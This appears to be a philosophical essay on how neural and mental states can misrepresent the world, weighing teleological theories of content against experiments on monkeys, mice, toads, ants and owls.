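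Artiga also notes that the illusion apparently affects only one of the brain's two main visual pathways, and that the other, which helps to guide movement, represents the sizes accurately. If so, someone could misjudge a circle's size and still reach for it correctly, which would be misrepresentation without misdirected behaviour.

Some errors occur even in the conditions a mechanism evolved in, because of a limit or trade-off in its design. A cockroach has appendages at its rear covered in hairs that respond to moving air. When the air moves fast enough, certain neurons fire and the cockroach takes evasive action. If the firing represents a predator, it is false whenever a draught causes it, and Artiga thinks it is probably false most of the time. The hairs can detect moving air but not what is moving it. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the cockroach would miss more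 predators.

Finally, a system can receive a correct signal and misuse it. Suppose one of Papineau's monkeys hears a leopard call when there is a leopard, but looks up as if for an eagle. The call was true, so the fault lies in the monkey's response. Something similar can happen inside one brain if the visual system correctly represents a cup on the left but a damaged motor system sends the hand to the right.

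| Example | Is the signal false? | Is a part faulty? |
|---|---|---|
| A frog with brain damage snaps at its own leg | Yes | Yes |
| A person misjudges the Ebbinghaus circles | Yes | No |
| A cockroach flees from a draught | Yes | No |
| A monkey looks up on hearing a true leopard call | No | Perhaps, in the listener |

Behaviour can also fail when nothing in the animal has gone wrong. A frog may correctly represent a fly and snap at the right place, but a bird may take the fly first.

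These failures can be hard to tell apart by watching a single animal, but comparisons help. If damage caused the error, healthy members of the species usually don't make it. An illusion affects healthy animals too, but only when stimuli are arranged in particular ways, whereas a design limit causes them to make errors in everyday life. If the fault lies downstream of the signal, the signal should still correspond to the object even though the behaviour misses it. Checking this requires already knowing what the signal represents, as it did for people wearing glasses that flip the image.

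### False beliefs and delusions

Suppose a woman is waiting for a bus to the city centre at a stop it no longer serves. Bielecka and Marcinów (2017), in *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology*, use a case like this to show how a false belief can make behaviour reasonable. Waiting would be irrational if she knew that no bus was coming, but it makes sense because she believes the old timetable. If we couldn't say that she misrepresents the timetable, it would be hard to avoid concluding that she is irrational.

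She may also have formed her belief in a perfectly good way. If the bus came every morning for ten years and the company withdrew it yesterday, she believes what her experience supports. The world has changed since she learned about it, so her error is a little like an illusion, in which a system that works properly operates in unusual conditions.

We would judge her differently if she had read a large notice at the stop. Toribio gives the example of Joe, a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St Louis. Joe still asserts that St Louis is larger than London, and he should have known better. Toribio says that a bird that avoids a harmless butterfly because of its colour has also made a mistake, but we can't say that the bird should have known better. Toribio thinks teleological theories can explain the bird's kind of mistake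 but not Joe's.

This objection combines falsity and blame, which seem separable. Someone who had no way of knowing about the bus and someone who ignored the notice have the same false belief, and it is false for the same reason, but only the second person is to blame. A teleological account could therefore explain why both beliefs are false and leave blame, like other claims about what people ought to believe, to a separate theory. But Toribio also points out that Joe's assertion would be false even if he never had anything to do with any of the three cities. No failed action would then reveal the mistake, so an account based on what beliefs are for also has to cover beliefs that may never guide action.

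A delusion differs from an ordinary false belief mainly in how the person responds to evidence against it. The woman at the stop would presumably leave if a neighbour told her about the new timetable. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference, that someone firmly holds despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. The definition excludes beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture, such as articles of religious faith.

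Bielecka and Marcinów think this definition is too broad because it seems to include magical thinking, such as the belief that one makes a street lamp go out by walking past it. Some researchers also deny that delusions are beliefs. But the definition does suggest where the malfunction might be. On an influential account by Max Coltheart and colleagues, delusions about a single theme have two causes. One produces the strange idea. The other is a fault in the system that ought to correct the belief, which prevents the person from evaluating the idea properly and rejecting it.

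The fault that prevents someone from weighing evidence is different from the falsity of the belief. Suppose a man is convinced, against all the evidence, that a cancelled bus still runs. One morning the company happens to restore the route. His belief is now true, so by the DSM-5 definition it isn't a delusion. But whatever prevented him from weighing the evidence is still faulty.

Delusions are a problem for Bickhard's view that an organism can represent only if it can detect its own errors. If a deluded person has permanently lost the ability to detect a certain kind of error, then on this view her delusion isn't a representation, and so can't be a false one. Bielecka and Marcinów try to save the view by adding a historical function. Natural selection favoured the person's error-detecting mechanism because it detected errors, so detecting errors is still its function even if it no longer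 works. The delusion can then be a misrepresentation that a working mechanism would have corrected. This seems a reasonable repair, though it means that the organism's present organisation is not enough to explain its errors.

The same paper extends this account to animals. Gus, a polar bear in New York's Central Park Zoo, spent about 80 per cent of his waking hours swimming in figures of eight. After his keepers gave him barrels to play with, this fell to about 10 per cent. Bielecka and Marcinów suggest that Gus might have misrepresented his swimming as a way out of the zoo. They present this as an assumption, and the reported behaviour gives little reason to accept it. Wild polar bears swim for miles, so the swimming could have made up for a lack of activity, or relieved anxiety, without Gus representing anything falsely. The drop in swimming fits these explanations at least as well, since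 the barrels didn't offer him a way out.

A dog that constantly hallucinated a fly would be a clearer case of misrepresentation, because it would be snapping at something that wasn't there. But this example is invented, and vets seldom diagnose hallucinations in dogs or cats. Non-human animals may have delusions or hallucinations, but repetitive behaviour alone doesn't establish this, because it could result from a malfunction that has nothing to do with representation.

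### An alarm that is usually false

A healthy system may produce more false representations than true ones, and an animal may be better off as a result. Suppose that an animal loses 100 units if a predator catches it and 1 unit if it flees, and that fleeing always works. If the chance that a predator is near is p, the animal loses 100p units on average by staying and 1 unit by fleeing. Fleeing is therefore better whenever 100p > 1, or when the chance of a predator is more than 1 per cent.

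Now suppose the animal hears 100 rustles, of which predators cause 5 and the wind causes the rest. We can compare four possible alarms, counting an alarm's silence as representing that there is no predator:

| When the alarm goes off | Flights | Predators missed | Times wrong | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every rustle | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| At 4 loud rustles, 3 of them from predators | 4 | 2 | 3 | 204 |
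| Never | 0 | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Only for predators | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The alarm that goes off at every rustle is false 19 times in 20, but the animal loses less than half as much with it as with the alarm for loud rustles, which is wrong only 3 times in 100. The animal loses the most with an alarm that never goes off, even though that alarm is right 95 times in 100. Graham calls a sensitive alarm like the one in the first row effective but unreliable. A perfect alarm would be better still, but the sound of a rustle may not be enough to make one possible.

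On Millikan's theory, the alarm represents a predator, not just a chance above 1 per cent that there is one, because fleeing saved the animal's ancestors from predators. The alarm is therefore usually false, although it would be correct every time if it represented only the chance.

Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, raises a similar doubt about whether such an animal represents danger at all. It may represent only a nearby sound or a sudden change in its surroundings. Vicente concludes that this wouldn't make much difference, because representing sudden changes that hadn't happened could also be useful.

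### Burge's objection

If a false alarm can benefit an animal, it is hard to see how biological success could set the standard by which the alarm is false. Tyler Burge thinks there is a "root mismatch" between accuracy and biological success. In passages from *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that Graham quotes, Burge argues that natural selection favours whatever helps animals to survive and reproduce, and that accuracy doesn't help in itself. An accurate state that made no difference to an animal's behaviour would do nothing for its survival. Burge therefore says that the function of a so-called predator detector is to start an escape, not to detect predators.

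Burge imagines an animal like a rabbit that becomes stronger and more agile every time an alarm makes it run. A false alarm therefore improves its chances of escaping a real predator later. The alarm has misrepresented the animal's surroundings, but Burge says the mechanism has not failed in any biological sense. If that is right, purpose may provide a standard of usefulness, but not the standard of accuracy that the argument from error requires.

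Graham replies that something can be a biological function without being valuable in itself. Matching the snow isn't good for a polar bear in itself, as eating or finding a mate is, but it helps to explain how white fur lets the bear approach its prey unseen. Pumping a liquid isn't valuable in itself either, but pumping blood is still the heart's function. Similarly, accuracy can be a function of perception if it helps to explain how perception keeps animals alive.

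The sensitive alarm illustrates this reply. Over the 100 rustles, it leaves the animal 400 units better off than never fleeing would. All of that gain comes from the 5 occasions when the alarm was true, because the animal gained nothing by fleeing on the other 95. If the alarm went off equally often, but never when a predator was near, the animal would lose 100 units by fleeing and still be caught 5 times. The system's success can therefore depend on accurate alarms even when most alarms are inaccurate.

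Graham also thinks that the mechanism in Burge's rabbit-like animal has two functions. It may be for making the animal exercise as well as for representing danger, just as a tongue is for both eating and talking. A false alarm gets the animal to exercise but fails to represent danger correctly. Likewise, a fire alarm that goes off by mistake is still a false alarm, even if it gives people useful practice in leaving a building.

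This answer needs a reason to connect the alarm's accuracy with danger rather than exercise, and Millikan's theory can supply one. Exercise makes the animal stronger whether or not a predator is near, so that benefit doesn't require the alarm to correspond to anything. But escaping works only if there is something to escape from. The exercise function therefore adds nothing to the alarm's accuracy condition. If exercise were the only benefit the mechanism had ever provided, there would be no reason to call it an alarm.

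Vicente reaches a similar conclusion from Dretske's theory. Suppose a neural state often occurs when there is danger, and comes to make an animal flee. If natural selection then favours this arrangement, the state acquires the functions of indicating danger and causing flight. It can cause flight as it should but fail to indicate danger, as in a false alarm, or indicate danger correctly but fail to cause flight, as when the animal's legs don't respond.

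Vicente accepts that this requires changing the usual definition of a function as an effect that natural selection favoured. The state causes flight, but indicating danger isn't one of its effects, so strictly it can't be a function under that definition. The definition would have to allow functions that concern a state's causes as well. This seems a modest change, since natural selection favoured the flight partly because of its timing.

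On Millikan's theory, the producer's function is to signal danger and the consumer's is to escape, and either system can succeed by luck. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, recounts Millikan's example of a chameleon whose skin fails to match its background. A passer-by feels sorry for the conspicuous animal and moves it to a different surface. Its skin now matches the background, as it is supposed to, but not in the way that earlier chameleons achieved this. Likewise, an animal's benefiting from a false state by luck doesn't make the state true.

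These replies show that accuracy can be one of perception's functions. They don't show that a state has an accuracy condition only because it has a function, and Graham doesn't try to show this. Graham imagines an animal that sees accurately but no longer moves, has no predators, and feeds like a plant. Its sight may have contributed nothing to its survival for so long that the sight has lost its function, but the animal still seems to see correctly or incorrectly. Someone who bases functions on ancient selection could say that the animal's eyes are still for seeing, but anyone who requires a recent contribution to survival has to either deny that the animal's perceptions can be wrong or accept that their accuracy no longer depends on a present function.

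### States that are always wrong and always useful

In the example of the rustles, the alarm is useful because some alarms are true. Mendelovici raises the harder possibility of a state that is useful although it is never true. A test is reliable if it gives much the same result each time, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A college entrance test might give each student nearly the same score every time but predict poorly how well the student will do at college. Reliable misrepresentation is similar, because an organism gets something wrong in the same way every time.

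Mendelovici's later paper makes the definition stricter. A state reliably misrepresents a property if the organism is wrong every time it uses the state to attribute that property, and makes this error in the same kinds of circumstances. The cockroach's alarm doesn't qualify, since it is sometimes true. The Ebbinghaus illusion probably doesn't either, because the state that represents the circle as having a certain size may represent other circles accurately.

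Even if nothing really has the colours we see, someone could still find her car by looking for a red one, because the car would look red every time. Taste could work the same way. If sugary foods seem sweet and many poisonous substances seem bitter, the difference helps us choose what to eat, even if nothing is really sweet or bitter.

Teleological accounts can't easily allow for colour experiences that are false but useful. If responding to the way surfaces reflect light helped our ancestors, then on such an account colour experiences represent the way surfaces reflect light, and they are mostly true. They could represent colours falsely if the world had once contained colours and then lost them. But natural selection would continue to favour experiences that tracked reflected light, and their content would eventually change to match. Mendelovici thinks the problem is that theories of this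 kind tie truth to some other sort of success, so a state can't be false unless something else has gone wrong.

Artiga replies that a teleological account can allow for almost all persistent errors. On the view that toads represent flies, for example, toads that snapped at other things after flies died out would be wrong every time. Artiga accepts that the theory rules out one case, in which a state represents something other than the property that explains why natural selection favoured that state. But Artiga regards this as a restatement of the theory rather than an objection to it.

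Mendelovici answers that a theory's immediate consequences can still be unacceptable. This theory would make it too easy to prove that colours exist. We would only have to notice that we experience colours, and that these experiences are useful in the way that, according to the theory, fixes their content. Normally, we would also examine the objects to see whether they had the properties they seem to have.

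Artiga defends this sort of inference with an example from research on the fear of spiders. Some psychologists think mammals evolved a tendency to fear spiders. Critics object that only about 0.1 per cent of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous, so they doubt that the fear was much of an advantage. Both sides assume that if the fear evolved as a response to poisonous spiders, there must have been enough of them in the past to make it useful. Artiga thinks it is equally reasonable to infer that a property existed if it explains why we can represent it.

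Mendelovici accepts that a property must have existed if it explains the evolution of a state. But we can't tell just from experiencing colours that colours, rather than ways of reflecting light, explain why the experiences evolved. Connecting what we represent with what explains our evolution requires the teleological theory. The two philosophers disagree about that connection, so the spider example doesn't settle the matter.

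How serious the problem is seems to depend on whether we have evidence about a state's content apart from its usefulness. The way colours look to us is evidence of this kind, and some people find it hard to believe that red looks like a way of reflecting light. Mendelovici also mentions heaviness. Feeling how heavy things are helps us tell them apart, but it may also lead us to expect that something hard to lift on Earth will be hard to lift on the Moon. Perhaps we wrongly perceive heaviness as belonging to the object alone. But a defender of the teleological account could say that we correctly perceive how hard the object is to lift here, and that our belief about the Moon is mistaken. We have no comparable evidence that the firing of a cockroach's neurons represents a property that nothing has ever had.

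### The standard that purpose can set

Defenders of the teleological account can best answer these objections by claiming that a system's past successes can depend on a correspondence between its states and the world, and that this correspondence sets the standard of accuracy for later states. They shouldn't equate accuracy with usefulness or inaccuracy with malfunction, because a state can fail this standard even when the error does little harm or is beneficial, or when a healthy brain could not have avoided it. An animal that flees from the wind has made an error because its alarm is for escaping from predators, even if fleeing was the best thing it could have done.

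This claim covers alarms, illusions and many everyday beliefs, but it has a limit. If no success ever depended on a state's being true, purpose gives no reason to count the state as false. Someone who is sure that colour experiences are useful but always wrong therefore needs another source for the accuracy conditions of those experiences. Burge could also accept that perception is often for representing the world accurately, and still hold that perceptions would have accuracy conditions even if they weren't for anything. Purpose is still a good explanation of the standard of accuracy in many cases, but the distinction between accuracy and success doesn't show that every such standard comes from a purpose.

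## Experiments in which false neural signals misdirect behaviour

Experimenters can produce neural activity directly, without the object that usually causes it. If the animal then behaves as it would with that object in front of it, the activity looks like a clear case of a false signal. When a walker jumps back from a rope as if it were a snake, a sceptic can say that her visual system correctly registered a long, coiled shape. The sceptic can't say this about the experiment, because nothing of the relevant shape is in view. Experimenters also know far more about the causes and effects of the signal they produce than about those of an ordinary mistake, so it is easier to see at what point calling the signal false requires an assumption about purpose.

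### Electrical stimulation and moving dots

More than 90 per cent of the neurons in MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex, respond selectively to the direction of motion. Neurons that prefer the same direction lie close together, so a weak current can activate a group that mostly prefers, say, rightward motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes how such a current affects a monkey's judgement. Rhesus monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots, some of which moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest moved at random. Each monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and got a drink if it was right. On half of the trials, in random order, a current of 10 microamps flowed through an electrode in MT for as long as the dots were on the screen.

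The experimenters stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys, and the current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of them. At 29 of these, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. In one experiment the current had the same effect as making another 7.7 per cent of the dots move in that direction, and in another the figure was 20.1 per cent. In one monkey, neurons with opposite preferences lay only 250 micrometres apart, and stimulating the two groups biased its choices in opposite directions. When the stimulated neurons preferred rightward motion, the monkey's answers would have suited a display in which more of the dots were moving right.

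Later experiments have repeated the effect and shown it to be more complicated. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports results from stimulating 102 sites in three monkeys. The size of the effect depended on how strongly the neurons were also tuned to depth. Their activity may therefore represent that something is moving right at a certain distance, not just that it is moving right.

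*Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews similar results for other features. For example, monkeys sorting pictures into faces and other things chose "face" more often when a current activated face-selective neurons in the temporal lobe. But even when neurons' activity correlates with a feature, stimulating them doesn't always change judgements about it. Some neurons in an area next to MT respond to the monkey's direction of movement, using signals from both the eyes and the balance organs of the inner ear. Stimulating them biased judgements of this direction when the animals relied on vision, but not when they relied on balance.

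### Whether the current changes the percept or only the decision

The current might change a monkey's answer without changing how the dots look, for instance by acting as a command to move the eyes towards one of the lights. Newsome and colleagues think this very unlikely, partly because the preferred direction and the eye movement that reported it both varied from site to site. The effect also shrank or disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons cover.

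The current could still bias the monkey's answer at some later stage. In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) let two monkeys show how confident they were. On some trials, a third target appeared after the dots had gone, offering a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys chose it more often when the motion had been weak or brief.

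Stimulation at 63 sites, in MT and the neighbouring area MST, altered the monkeys' confidence in the way that real motion does, which it shouldn't have done if the current simply forced an answer some of the time. When the dots moved in the neurons' preferred direction, stimulated monkeys took the certain reward less often, as though the motion were stronger. When the dots moved the other way, they took it more often. Adding real motion to the display instead of a current produced much the same pattern. The monkeys could also express general doubt. A 75-microamp current, strong enough to activate neurons with many different preferences, made them take the certain reward slightly more often, 49 per cent of the time instead of 45.

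Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulation speeds up choices of the neurons' preferred direction and slows down choices of the opposite one. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* describes a task in which monkeys could report any direction rather than choosing between two, and stimulation could still draw their reports towards the neurons' preferred direction.

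These results count against the idea that the current merely forces an answer, but they don't establish that the dots looked different. In the model Fetsch and colleagues use, the brain adds up evidence about the motion, and both choice and confidence depend on the total. A current that added to the total without affecting how the dots looked should produce the same results. Fetsch and colleagues accept that we don't know what the monkeys experienced.

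People can describe what they see, but the evidence from human patients is patchy. Cicmil and Krug mention a patient with an electrode over a colour-sensitive region who saw a "blue, purple colour" during stimulation. Responses recorded from the same electrode were strongest for blue-purple. The results for faces conflict. In one study, stimulation at about two-thirds of the face-selective sites either caused face-related hallucinations or briefly disrupted patients' ability to name familiar faces. In another, stimulating the fusiform face area produced nothing or a simple spot of light. When Cicmil and Krug wrote, nobody had specifically tested the human counterpart of MT in this way.

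The argument from error does not depend much on whether the current changes the monkey's percept or its decision. If the percept is unchanged, the monkey sees the dots correctly and then misjudges them, so the false state occurs at a later stage.

Firing in these neurons makes the monkey more likely to report the direction that the firing normally correlates with, and we can say this without assuming any purpose. Pohl and colleagues would call the correlation "sensitivity" and the effect "functionality". Neither makes the firing false, because, as in the disjunction problem, the firing still correlates with "rightward motion or an electric current".

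The reward rule isn't a reliable standard for judging the neural signal, because the experimenters chose it and it doesn't always match what we would say about the signal. A monkey that reports rightward motion when the dots move left gets no drink, whatever caused its answer. But when all the dots moved at random, Fetsch and colleagues rewarded the monkeys at random too, so neither answer was wrong, although the current made the neurons fire as if there were rightward motion. When the dots did move right, the current made a correct answer more likely, but the signal exaggerated the motion. To call the signal false in the random case and exaggerated in the rightward case, we have to compare it with the motion of the dots, which assumes that the neurons are for tracking motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses MT's processing of motion information as a standard example of a brain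 area's function.

### Place cells and a reward zone

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) used mice whose neurons glowed when active and responded to laser light. This let them find a mouse's place cells and switch on the ones they wanted. With its head held still, each mouse ran along a virtual track two metres long. To earn sugar water, it had to wait three seconds in a reward zone and lick at least three times. It failed if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the wall at the end. Before any stimulation, the mice succeeded on 61 per cent of trials.

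When a mouse reached a point before the reward zone, the laser activated cells that normally fired in the reward zone. On average, only about 15 of these cells responded, while the microscope was following some 600 hippocampal neurons at a time. In 12 sessions with 8 mice, the animals licked more at the stimulation point than they had before, and the increase was greater when more cells responded. Licking there would have been appropriate if the mouse had already reached the reward zone.

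In 9 sessions with 7 mice, the laser fired at the same point but activated place cells for the start of the track. This didn't increase licking, but the mice ran past the reward zone more often than they did when the laser activated reward-zone cells. Running on would have suited animals that had only just set off. Activating a larger number of neurons that weren't place cells neither increased licking nor made the mice run past the reward zone more often.

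The cells that fire in the reward zone might also carry an instruction to lick or an expectation of sugar, rather than a location, since mice slow down and lick there. Robinson and colleagues note that place cells often carry information about other things, including value. The start-zone cells are harder to explain this way. Their effect on running appeared after the laser had stopped, and on some trials the mouse stopped in the reward zone but failed to lick in time. An instruction to keep running wouldn't produce that, but a mouse that didn't realise it had arrived might behave like this.

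Even if the cells do represent location, it isn't obvious that stimulation makes them wrong, because the mouse was never on the track. Its head stayed in the same spot in the laboratory throughout. The cells' activity normally matches the mouse's position on the virtual track, and the laser makes it wrong, but it fails to match the mouse's position in the laboratory on every trial, with or without the laser. The virtual track is the natural standard, because position on the track determines whether licking brings sugar, and the mice learned the track to get the sugar. But this choice relies on what the activity is for. Someone who thought that only evolution gives place cells a purpose could say that they are for representing real places, so their activity is wrong throughout the experiment.

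Stimulation also had an effect that neither description fully covers. As a session went on, mice whose reward-zone cells were activated by the laser began to slow down before they reached the stimulation point. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the mice had come to anticipate that point. If so, a false signal about the reward zone may have taught them something about the stimulation point.

### A harmless box and a foot shock

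Whether a memory is accurate depends on what happened in the past, so an experimenter can make one false by changing what the animal associates with a past event. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, did this with mice in which they could label neurons active during a chosen period, and later reactivate them with light. The procedure had three steps:

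1. A mouse explored a harmless box, A, while the neurons active in its dentate gyrus (a part of the hippocampus) acquired a light-sensitive protein.
2. The next day, the mouse received foot shocks in a different box, B, while light reactivated the neurons from box A.
3. The mouse then went back to box A, and also into a new box, C.

The 8 mice in this group froze in box A, where they had never had a shock, but froze no more than usual in box C. Six mice without the light-sensitive protein didn't show the effect. A second experiment, with 11 mice and two control groups of 12 and 9, gave the same result even though the mice had already explored box C. When the light came on in a fourth box, D, the mice froze about 25 per cent of the time. In another experiment, 8 mice avoided whichever of two chambers corresponded to the neurons that the light had reactivated during the shocks.

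The memory that the light reactivated in box B was of a harmless place, and it became frightening only because the shocks came at the same time. People sometimes mistakenly describe this as the reactivation of a fear memory. The same laboratory had earlier done the simpler experiment of reactivating a memory that was already frightening, and others have since repeated it. In *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory in hippocampal dentate gyrus*, for instance, mice that had received shocks in one box froze in another when light reactivated the neurons that had been active during the shocks.

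The false memory didn't appear when Ramirez and colleagues reactivated neurons in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. They suggest this is because different boxes activate many of the same CA1 neurons. The overlap between two boxes was about 30 per cent in CA1, compared with about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus. The frequency of the light pulses may matter too. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* cites later findings that memories in CA1 respond better to 4 pulses of light a second than to 20.

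*Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026), a review of studies up to January 2026, lists evidence that the labelled neurons are not a switch for freezing. In one study, whether reactivating the neurons made mice freeze depended on where the mice were. In another, experimenters reactivated neurons labelled during a frightening experience while the mice had a rewarding one, and the mice's response to reactivation changed from fear to attraction. These results suggest that the neurons represent a place or an episode, which the mouse associates with danger.

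Ramirez and colleagues describe the neurons' activity as a conditioned stimulus, like a tone that an animal learns to associate with a shock. That description is accurate. The activity occurred together with shocks, the mouse learned this, and it froze when box A caused the activity again. In this sense, the mouse learned something true about its own neurons. The memory is false only if the activity represents box A, so that the mouse has associated the shocks with the wrong box.

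The activity's causes don't settle this, because by then they included both box A and the light. We get the usual verdict by assuming that these neurons are for recognising a place when the mouse returns to it, and that learning about shocks is for avoiding places where shocks occur. On those assumptions, the mouse froze in a place that its learning was not supposed to make it fear. Studying how the mouse recalls the shock in more detail probably wouldn't provide another basis for the verdict. Susumu Tonegawa, who led the research, says in MIT News' *Neuroscientists plant false memories in the brain* that the neural mechanism of recall is the same for false and genuine memories.

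### Damage and the loss of selectivity

Damage sometimes makes an animal less sensitive without giving it false signals. When Newsome and colleagues destroyed a few square millimetres of MT with a toxin, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction. Its ability to see the orientation of stationary stripes didn't change, and within a week of daily practice it judged motion as well as before. Its extra mistakes seem to have come from a lack of information, and nothing suggests they favoured one direction.

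Damage to the thalamus makes frogs snap at their own limbs, and it also changes what toads try to catch. A healthy toad turns towards small moving things and snaps at them, but ducks or turns away from large ones. Jörg-Peter Ewert found that toads with damage to the pretectal part of the thalamus, which normally restrains the optic tectum, tried to catch almost anything that moved, including large objects they would otherwise have avoided. Snapping at a large object would be appropriate if it were prey.

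Ewert's recordings suggest that the damage changes such a toad's neural signal as well as its behaviour. Certain neurons in the tectum normally respond much more to wormlike shapes than to other shapes, and after the damage they lost much of this selectivity. This counts against the view that the toad still recognises a threat and has only lost some inhibition of its snapping, in which case its signal would be true and the fault would lie in the response.

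A current in MT lasts for a second or two, and the neurons go back to tracking motion between trials, so someone could still hope to find their content in what they usually do. In the toad, what the neurons usually do has changed. If their content depended only on their present correlations and effects, they would represent "something moving", and the toad would be right every time. The toad mistakes a large object for prey only if the neurons keep a function they can no longer perform, as a damaged pineal gland does.

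### Rotated eyes and altered legs

In the 1940s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of newts and frogs by 180 degrees. When he held food above one of these animals, it lunged downwards, and when the food was behind it, it lunged forwards. The strikes would have been on target if the food had been in the opposite place. The animals kept making this mistake for months and showed no sign of learning from it.

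Sperry's result by itself shows only that each part of the retina kept its old connection with a direction of movement. The animal's brain may have correctly registered where on the retina the light was falling. The strike went wrong because light on that part of the retina now came from the opposite side, and we count this as an error about the food because the strike was for catching it.

A desert ant that has found food walks roughly straight back to its nest, and if the nest isn't where it expects, it searches around that spot. In *The Ant Odometer* (2006), Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf let *Cataglyphis fortis* ants walk 10 metres from their nest to a feeder. They then lengthened some ants' legs with glued-on pig-bristle stilts, shortened others' to stumps, and recorded where the ants searched for the nest on the way home.

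| Legs on the way out | Legs on the way home | Distance at which the ants searched |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | About 10 metres |
| Normal | Stilts | About 15 metres |
| Normal | Stumps | About 6 metres |
| Stilts | Stilts | 10 to 11 metres |
| Stumps | Stumps | 10 to 11 metres |

The ants behaved as though they were taking as many steps home as they had taken out, so they overshot the nest when their steps were longer and stopped short of it when their steps were shorter. An ant on new stilts searches in the wrong place, but the same number of steps would have brought it to the nest if its legs were still their old length.

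The ant's internal state is accurate in every row of the table if it represents a number of steps, but wrong in the second and third rows if it represents a distance. The measurements don't favour either interpretation, since they show only how search distance varies with leg length. The reason to favour distance is that the state's function is to get the ant home, and a given number of steps does that only when it covers the right distance.

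In the last two rows of the table, ants that had walked out from the nest on stilts or stumps no longer misjudged the journey back. They needn't have discovered any mistake to improve, because their steps were again the same length in both directions, so the method that had earlier produced errors now worked.

### Owls that recalibrate

Barn owls can change the system that produces their errors. An owl can locate a mouse in the dark by sound, and its optic tectum contains a map of the directions of sounds, aligned with a map of the directions of things it sees. Eric Knudsen and his colleagues raised young owls with prisms over their eyes that shifted their view to one side, often by 23 degrees. At first the two maps were misaligned, so a mouse rustling straight ahead would have seemed to be in one place by sound and another by sight. Over several weeks, the neurons' responses to sound shifted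 until they matched the displaced vision. Young owls adjusted much more fully than adults.

The owls' behaviour shifted with the map. An owl that had adapted to the prisms turned its head to one side of a sound, even in darkness. After the experimenters removed the prisms, it kept making this mistake for a while and then recovered.

This kind of recalibration is good evidence that the owl's brain has a standard of its own. A mismatch between sight and sound changes the connections between neurons in ways that reduce the mismatch, and the changes largely stop once it is gone. If the standard existed only in a scientist's description, we could not explain why the map moved in one direction and not the other.

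But the owls adjusted their hearing to agree with their vision, which isn't the same as making it accurate. Before the map moved, they heard sounds in the right place, while the prisms made their vision wrong. Recalibration made their hearing wrong too. Like the circuit that stops representing a snake because the snake is too cold to move, the owls' brains revised a state that had been correct.

If we assume that the mechanism has a purpose, we can explain both what the owl's brain did and why the result was a mistake. Vision usually locates things more precisely than hearing, so adjusting hearing to match vision usually helps an owl find things by sound. When the owl wore prisms, the mechanism aligned the visual and auditory maps as it was supposed to, but this no longer led the owl to the source of the sound. If we considered only whether the mismatch between the maps disappeared, we would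 have to count the adapted owl as a complete success.

The owls and Sperry's newts differ, but both make errors. A newt that lunges away from its food has failed to get it, whether or not its brain can change as a result.

The monkeys in the confidence experiment fall somewhere in between. Fetsch and colleagues found that they developed a bias against the direction that the current favoured, which won back some of the drinks they were losing. The monkeys applied this bias to every trial. If they had been able to tell which trials came with a current, they could have discounted the signal on those trials alone. The bias reduced the errors that the current caused but led to more errors on the trials without a current, when the signals from MT were normal.

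## What a standard of accuracy adds to the explanation of behaviour

When a mouse licks at the wrong point on a track, its tongue moves because earlier brain activity causes motor neurons to fire, which makes certain muscles contract. If we could trace all of these causes, we would have a complete explanation of the lick without asking whether any of the activity was accurate. A burst of firing also has the same effect on the next neuron whether or not it is accurate. So it is hard to see what we add to the explanation by saying that the mouse's brain misrepresented where the mouse was.

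The place-cell experiment by Robinson and colleagues is a good test, because a laser made mice lick too early by activating cells that normally fire in the reward zone. If we assume that the cells represent the mouse's position, we can explain this in two ways:

| Stage | Causes only | With content |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The mouse got sugar water for licking in the reward zone, and its brain changed so that firing in these cells helps to cause licking. | The mouse learned that licking in the reward zone brings sugar. |
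| The laser comes on | About 15 of these cells fire at a point where they are normally less active. | The cells represent, falsely, that the mouse is in the reward zone. |
| The mouse responds | The firing affects other neurons, and the mouse licks. | The mouse licks because that is how to get sugar in the reward zone. |
| The result | No sugar comes, because the equipment doesn't deliver it at this point. | No sugar comes, because the mouse isn't where its brain represents it as being. |

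Both columns describe the same events, and the falsehood in the right-hand column isn't an extra force on the tongue. If content explains anything here, it must do so in some way other than as another cause of the movement.

### Success and failure

According to Nicholas Shea, correct representation of the world can explain an animal's success, and misrepresentation can explain its failure. In the experiment, the mice tended to behave in ways that suited the place whose cells were firing. When cells for the reward zone fired there, a mouse stopped, licked and got its sugar. If those cells fired before the mouse reached the zone, it licked too early. When the laser activated cells for the start of the track instead, the mouse was more likely to run past the sugar.

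This pattern holds across mice whose brains differ in detail. The experimenters had to find each animal's place cells separately, and the laser activated a different small group of neurons in each. A list of the neurons that made one mouse lick would not help explain why the next mouse licked, but an explanation in terms of content would apply to both.

Generality alone doesn't show that we need content, though. "Cells that usually fire in the reward zone help to cause licking" is just as general, and it mentions only a correlation and an effect. If we add that licking brings sugar only in the reward zone, we can predict that the mouse will get no sugar when the laser misleads it into licking elsewhere.

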